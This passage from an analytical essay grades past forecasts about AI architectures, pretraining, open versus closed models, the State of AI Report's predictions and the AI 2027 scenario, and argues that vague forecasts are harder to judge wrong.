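| October 2024 | Metaculus | 72% | 13 |
| August 2025 | Manifold | 56% | 126 |
| November 2025 | Metaculus | 98% | 19 |
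| April 2026 | Manifold | 64% | 129 |

Metaculus forecasters became almost certain that Frankle would win the wager, at 98%, while Manifold traders stayed closer to even, at 64%. Both groups could see the same models and benchmarks, so the difference probably has more to do with the sites and the wording of the questions. Manifold traders have little reason to tie up play money for a year to correct a price, and one complained that the wager's page gives no details on what counts. If Frankle wins, the Brier score will be 0.0004 for the 98% forecast and 0.13 for the 64% forecast.

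Longer-range forecasts of the same kind have been confident and look right. In *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), Metaculus asked in July 2020 about December 2025, and the 65 forecasters reached 90%. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach cites a survey by Fichtl and colleagues that found only Transformers among the top ten models on every major benchmark. Dubach still thinks the field is moving on, partly because over 60% of the frontier models released in 2025 were mixtures of experts. According to a Manifold user who asked, Rush counts such models as Transformers as long as the experts are Transformers, so that evidence doesn't help Rush.

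### What counts as "transformer-like"

Hybrid designs are harder to classify. Kimi K3 uses linear attention in most of its layers, and NVIDIA's Nemotron models mix ordinary attention layers with Mamba, a state-space design developed from S4.

Attention scores each earlier token by comparing its list of numbers k with the current token's list q. Each token also has a list v with the information to pass along. Leaving out a scaling factor, the two kinds of attention combine the earlier tokens like this:

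ordinary attention: output = Σᵢ wᵢ vᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(q · kᵢ)

linear attention: output = Σᵢ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = S q, where S = Σᵢ vᵢ kᵢᵀ

Without the exponential, the model can compute the sum over earlier tokens in advance. It keeps one table, S, and adds v kᵀ to it for each new token. After 100,000 tokens, ordinary attention compares the next token with all 100,000, while linear attention only uses and updates S. Linear attention looks like a Transformer when written as a weighted sum over earlier tokens, and like a recurrent network, the older family that includes LSTMs, when written as updates to S. The two forms are mathematically equivalent, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which family K3 belongs to.

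Other prediction markets have tried to write a rule, and their rules disagree:

- Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* requires attention to do most of the mixing of information between tokens, and counts linear attention. K3 would qualify. A Nemotron model would qualify only if its attention layers did more of that work than its Mamba layers.
- Manifold's *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use* asks whether the best model is recognisable as an improved version of Meta's Llama, and treats state-space models as a new architecture. That makes Nemotron doubtful and K3 a matter of opinion.
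- Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* answers no only if the new design differs from Transformers at least as much as Transformers differ from recurrent networks, and counts a close call as yes. Both models would probably pass. Traders had this market at 97% in December 2025.

Rush had anticipated this problem. When asked in 2022 whether a diffusion model built from Transformer blocks would count, Rush wasn't sure and said the two of them would have to talk about it.

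The wager may not depend on hybrids, because neither K3 nor Nemotron leads most benchmarks. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the first two don't publish enough about their flagships for anyone to apply these rules. With less than a month left, Frankle looks very likely to win, but partly because people presume that no leading closed model has switched to mostly linear attention, and outsiders wouldn't know if one had.

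### "Pretraining as we know it will end"

Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left the company, told the NeurIPS conference in December 2024 that pretraining as we know it would end. Sutskever argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, so developers would run out of new text. He didn't say when this would happen or how to measure it.

For about a year the evidence seemed to favour this view. In February 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved his median forecast for artificial general intelligence from 2027 to 2028. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* quotes him naming "the pretraining slowdown" as a likely influence. A year later the group's best guess was still that no company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February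 2025, though it stressed that this was uncertain.

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its base models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own code. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so a loss of 0.69 means a perplexity of 2, roughly equivalent to choosing between two equally likely tokens. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The usual scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. OpenAI has asked other companies to publish the same record and, Zvi reports in *AI #196*, has proposed using it to measure the pace of progress.

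If Sutskever meant that pretraining would stop producing better models, OpenAI's record is strong evidence against the claim. The record covers only one company and only code, and if models wrote some of that code, it may be easier for later models to predict. Even so, it shows a sevenfold acceleration, whereas the claim implies that progress would stop.

But Sutskever may have meant only that developers would stop relying on text that people wrote. ByteDance's Zhu cited industry guesses that models wrote at least half of the leading American laboratories' pretraining text. If those guesses are accurate, the forecast was partly right in that sense. Pretraining has changed since 2022, but the words "as we know it" make the forecast compatible with either outcome, so it can't be scored. A judge might well have called it correct in January 2026 but would probably call it wrong in December.

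### Forecasts about open models

In their recap of 2025, Lambert and Brand forecast that the gap between open and closed models would stay within a few months during 2026. When they reviewed the forecast in July, Brand said it had largely held, and joked that they were safe because "we didn't put a concrete number" on it, so gaps of three, six or nine months would all fit the forecast.

Epoch's measurements of the gap for early 2026 were four months under its more generous rule and six under its stricter one. Both fit the forecast comfortably, but so would a gap that had doubled from three months to six. The forecast therefore can't be used to tell whether open models are keeping up or steadily falling behind, which is what most people want to know.

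On the podcast, Lambert admits to having expected the gap to grow because training was becoming so expensive, and says it now seems to be shrinking. The two discuss several possible reasons. Chinese companies may get more out of each dollar. An engineer at Moonshot suggested to Lambert that this could be because catching up is cheaper than exploring. The companies may also have far more computing power than before, from Chinese-made chips and chips in other countries, and they have fewer customers to serve with it.

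Lambert may be conceding too much, since Epoch's estimates of the lag and the gap barely changed. The expectation can't be scored because it had no date or measure.

They also expected open models to pass two trillion parameters, which is easy to check. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion, so they were right. They also forecast that an American developer would join the leading group of open-weight developers by late November 2026. Several made serious attempts. NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra, Poolside released two models, and Thinking Machines released Inkling, a trillion-parameter model that Lambert described as decent but not at the frontier. The best open-weight models are still Chinese. Because nobody defined the leading group, the result depends on how it is interpreted. The forecast failed if joining the group means matching the best models, but it may have succeeded if it means being among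 the top ten.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, made a bolder forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected open models to fade as secret algorithms gave American companies a lasting lead. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks this as wrong because DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only three to six months behind the frontier and had real innovations in their design. American companies did become more secretive, but Aschenbrenner was wrong to assume that capabilities couldn't spread without the algorithms.

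A newsletter forecast with a number and a deadline did better. Why Try AI's *AI predictions 2025* predicted that at least three other developers would match OpenAI's o3 by the end of 2025, and the writer later graded the forecast accurate. That grade seems fair, although the forecast didn't specify a benchmark. On Epoch's index, Google had passed o3 by several points, while xAI's Grok 4 was ahead by only 0.1.

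### A public scorecard since 2018

The State of AI Report, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has the longest record of this kind. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the report grades a year later without ever changing their wording. A prediction is graded "partial" if it got the direction right but missed a specific condition, such as a threshold that was approached but not crossed. The State of AI Report (2026) lists 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses among the 69 predictions graded so far, so 48% were full hits.

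Most of the 69 predictions are about companies, money and governments. Eleven are forecasts that a named method, design, tool or kind of scaling will work, spread or lead. Their outcomes in this table come from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists every verdict with a reason. The last column applies State of AI Report's definition of a partial verdict to the original wording.

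| Year | Forecast | Outcome | Published grade | Grade by the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Deep learning dominates the discussion, with no major alternative | Authors unsure how to judge it | Partial | Unscorable |
| 2018 | DeepMind has a breakthrough in StarCraft with reinforcement learning | AlphaStar beat a top player 5–0 | Hit | Hit |
| 2019 | A large company outside big tech adopts privacy-preserving machine learning | GSK, Merck and Novartis joined a shared project | Hit | Hit |
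| 2020 | The first model with 10 trillion parameters appears | Microsoft demonstrated training at up to 32 trillion | Hit | Partial |
| 2020 | Attention-based networks take the lead in computer vision | Vision Transformers ranked first on ImageNet | Hit | Hit |
| 2021 | Transformers replace recurrent networks in agents that beat humans at rich games | Two systems made progress towards this | Hit | Partial |
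| 2021 | A small hybrid matches the ImageNet record with a tenth of the parameters | 1.35 points short, with a fifth of the parameters | Hit | Partial |
| 2021 | JAX, a programming framework, grows from 1% to 5% of new code projects | Under 1% | Miss | Miss |
| 2022 | DeepMind trains a 10-billion-parameter multimodal model with reinforcement learning | Nothing disclosed | Miss | Miss |
| 2022 | A leading language model trains on ten times Chinchilla's data | GPT-4 reportedly used 9.3 times as much | Hit | Partial |
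| 2023 | Self-improving agents far surpass earlier results in a complex environment | Not yet | Miss | Miss |

The authors counted seven of these forecasts as hits, well above their usual rate. Only three of the seven clearly came true as worded. The ImageNet forecast missed both of its thresholds. The forecast about game-playing agents required them to beat humans, but the published reason for counting it as a hit mentions only progress. The hit for the 10-trillion-parameter forecast is easier to defend, since showing that software can train a model of that size is close to producing one.

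Outsiders, however, say the authors grade themselves harshly. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* (2025) calls their 5 out of 10 for the 2024 predictions tough but fair, and quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thought they could have claimed 7 or 8. This need not contradict the generous grades in the table, which are all for predictions from 2020 to 2022.

In November 2020, Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) asked users how many of the report's eight predictions its authors would judge true. The median answer from 31 forecasters was 4, and the result was 5. It would have been 4 if the authors had graded the 10-trillion forecast as a partial. The authors say a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of their predictions are about unlikely events, but the Metaculus forecasters expected about half of the 2020 predictions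 to come true.

The State of AI Report also says that its failed forecasts usually had the wrong timing rather than the wrong direction, and sometimes had the right trend but the wrong company. The technique forecasts partly fit this pattern. Those that extended something already working, such as attention or reinforcement learning, to a new field did well, while those that named the next step for one company or tool failed. DeepMind had just built Gato, a general model with about a billion parameters, and a version ten times larger must have looked like a natural successor.

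Three more predictions from the scorecard concern the spread of capabilities. The 2024 prediction that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests came true within months, when R1 did so. Another prediction from that year, that Apple's research would speed up the move to AI on personal devices, was wrong. The 2025 prediction that a Chinese company would overtake the Americans on a major leaderboard came true when Kimi K3 reached first place on a web development ranking, although the scorecard includes the caveat that this was one task and not general supremacy.

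### AI 2027 and its changing grades

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research. The group complained that claims about the future are often vague, and tried to make its own as concrete as possible. It has since graded its forecast more than once, mainly by comparing the pace of real events with the pace in the scenario.

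In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was expected to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted rise. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 104% of the pace in the central forecast of AI Futures Project's model, but at 66% of the pace shown in the originally published graph, which contained an error.

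Few of the scenario's predictions that can now be checked are about training techniques. One is that developers would use AI models to train other models to follow a written specification, but the authors say this was already true when they published the scenario and call it an easy prediction. Another is that developers would update models so frequently that the models would no longer really "finish training". The authors count this as right because GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably continuations of one base model. One reader, who had taken this to mean daily or weekly retraining, pointed out that the scenario never defined "frequently".

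The scenario's two main forecasts about methods are dated March 2027, so neither is due yet. One is that models will think in internal numbers instead of words, which Zhu also expects. The other is that developers will repeatedly let a model use a lot of computing on hard problems, then train the next version to get the same results quickly. This is a form of distillation in which the teacher is the same model with more time to think.

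In August, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. It also dropped some older predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores and, with them, the SWE-bench miss. This is a sensible way to measure the current pace but a poor way to keep a track record, and the increase reflects both faster progress and a different set of predictions.

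By November, the assessment had changed again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. If that is right, they calculate, the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. But METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, so it is far from certain that the speed-up is ahead of schedule. Within nine months, the same scenario went from looking clearly too fast to possibly too slow, so any single grade for a forecast still in progress deserves some suspicion.

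### Counting the forecasts

The next table combines all these forecasts. For the State of AI Report, it uses the grades based on the wording of the predictions. It leaves out the prediction that was already true and the markets' probabilities, which are forecasts about the same events. It includes Lambert's two open forecasts about MOPD's shape and Microsoft's next recipe.

| Forecasts | Hit | Partial | Miss | Unscorable | Not yet due |
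|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of AI Report, techniques | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| State of AI Report, spread of capabilities | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lambert and Brand, open models | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| *Situational Awareness*, open models | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Why Try AI, rivals to o3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sutskever, pretraining | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *AI 2027*, training methods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
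| Rush and Frankle, Transformers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Lambert, MOPD and Microsoft | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **7** | **4** | **5** | **6** | **5** |

Of the 16 forecasts that can be scored, 7 were hits, or 44%. Including the six that can't be scored, the rate would be between 32% (7 of 22, if all six were misses) and 59% (13 of 22, if all six were hits). Some of the verdicts are also close, and another judge could easily change two or three of them.

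Only one of the State of AI Report's 14 forecasts can't be scored, compared with five of the eight from other sources, leaving out those whose dates haven't arrived. Those five come from a talk, a podcast, an annual recap and a scenario, most of which weren't meant to be graded. Knowing that they will have to publish a grade in a year seems to make people write forecasts that can be proved wrong.

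### Do vague forecasts survive?

Even on the scorecard, forecasts with a numerical threshold did worse than those without one. Judged by their wording, the five forecasts with thresholds had three partial hits and two misses. The other six had three hits, one partial hit, one miss and one that can't be scored. With half credit for partial hits, that is 30% for the forecasts with thresholds and 70% for the scorable ones without. The difference narrows to 60% and 75% in the published grades, where near misses were graded more leniently.

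Eleven forecasts are too few to prove much, and the ones with numbers may have been harder to get right. But the pattern is what we would expect if vague forecasts are less likely to be judged wrong. It suggests that readers should consider a forecaster's hit rate together with how precise the forecasts were, since anyone can raise the rate by leaving out thresholds. One of the State of AI Report's nine predictions for 2027 is just "AGI 2027," with no threshold for judging whether it came true.

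People also choose which forecasts to bring up again. Benaich's announcement of the 2026 report mentions three past forecasts that came true, on NVIDIA's failed purchase of the chip designer Arm, on Transformers beyond language and on the open rival to o1. Readers can check the full list, where fewer than half came true, and the authors have written post-mortems of some of their worst misses. Most forecasters keep no such list. If someone wrote in 2023 that a now forgotten method was the future of training, neither they nor anyone else has a reason to mention it again. The table above has the same weakness, because it contains forecasts that somebody thought worth grading or that became famous. The true success rate for claims that a new technique will win is probably lower than in the table.

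A survey avoids much of this problem if its organisers set the questions in advance, put them to everyone and report every answer. The website AI Digest ran such a survey on AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, analyses the results. The forecasters expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but it scored 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. A scorecard compiled afterwards could have made the group look too optimistic or too pessimistic, depending on which of those questions it kept.

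The survey's questions were about scores, revenue and similar quantities, which are easier to measure than the use of a training method. Nobody seems to have run a similar survey on techniques, with a fixed list of methods, a date and a judge, so the record consists mostly of predictions that forecasters selected themselves and later remembered selectively.
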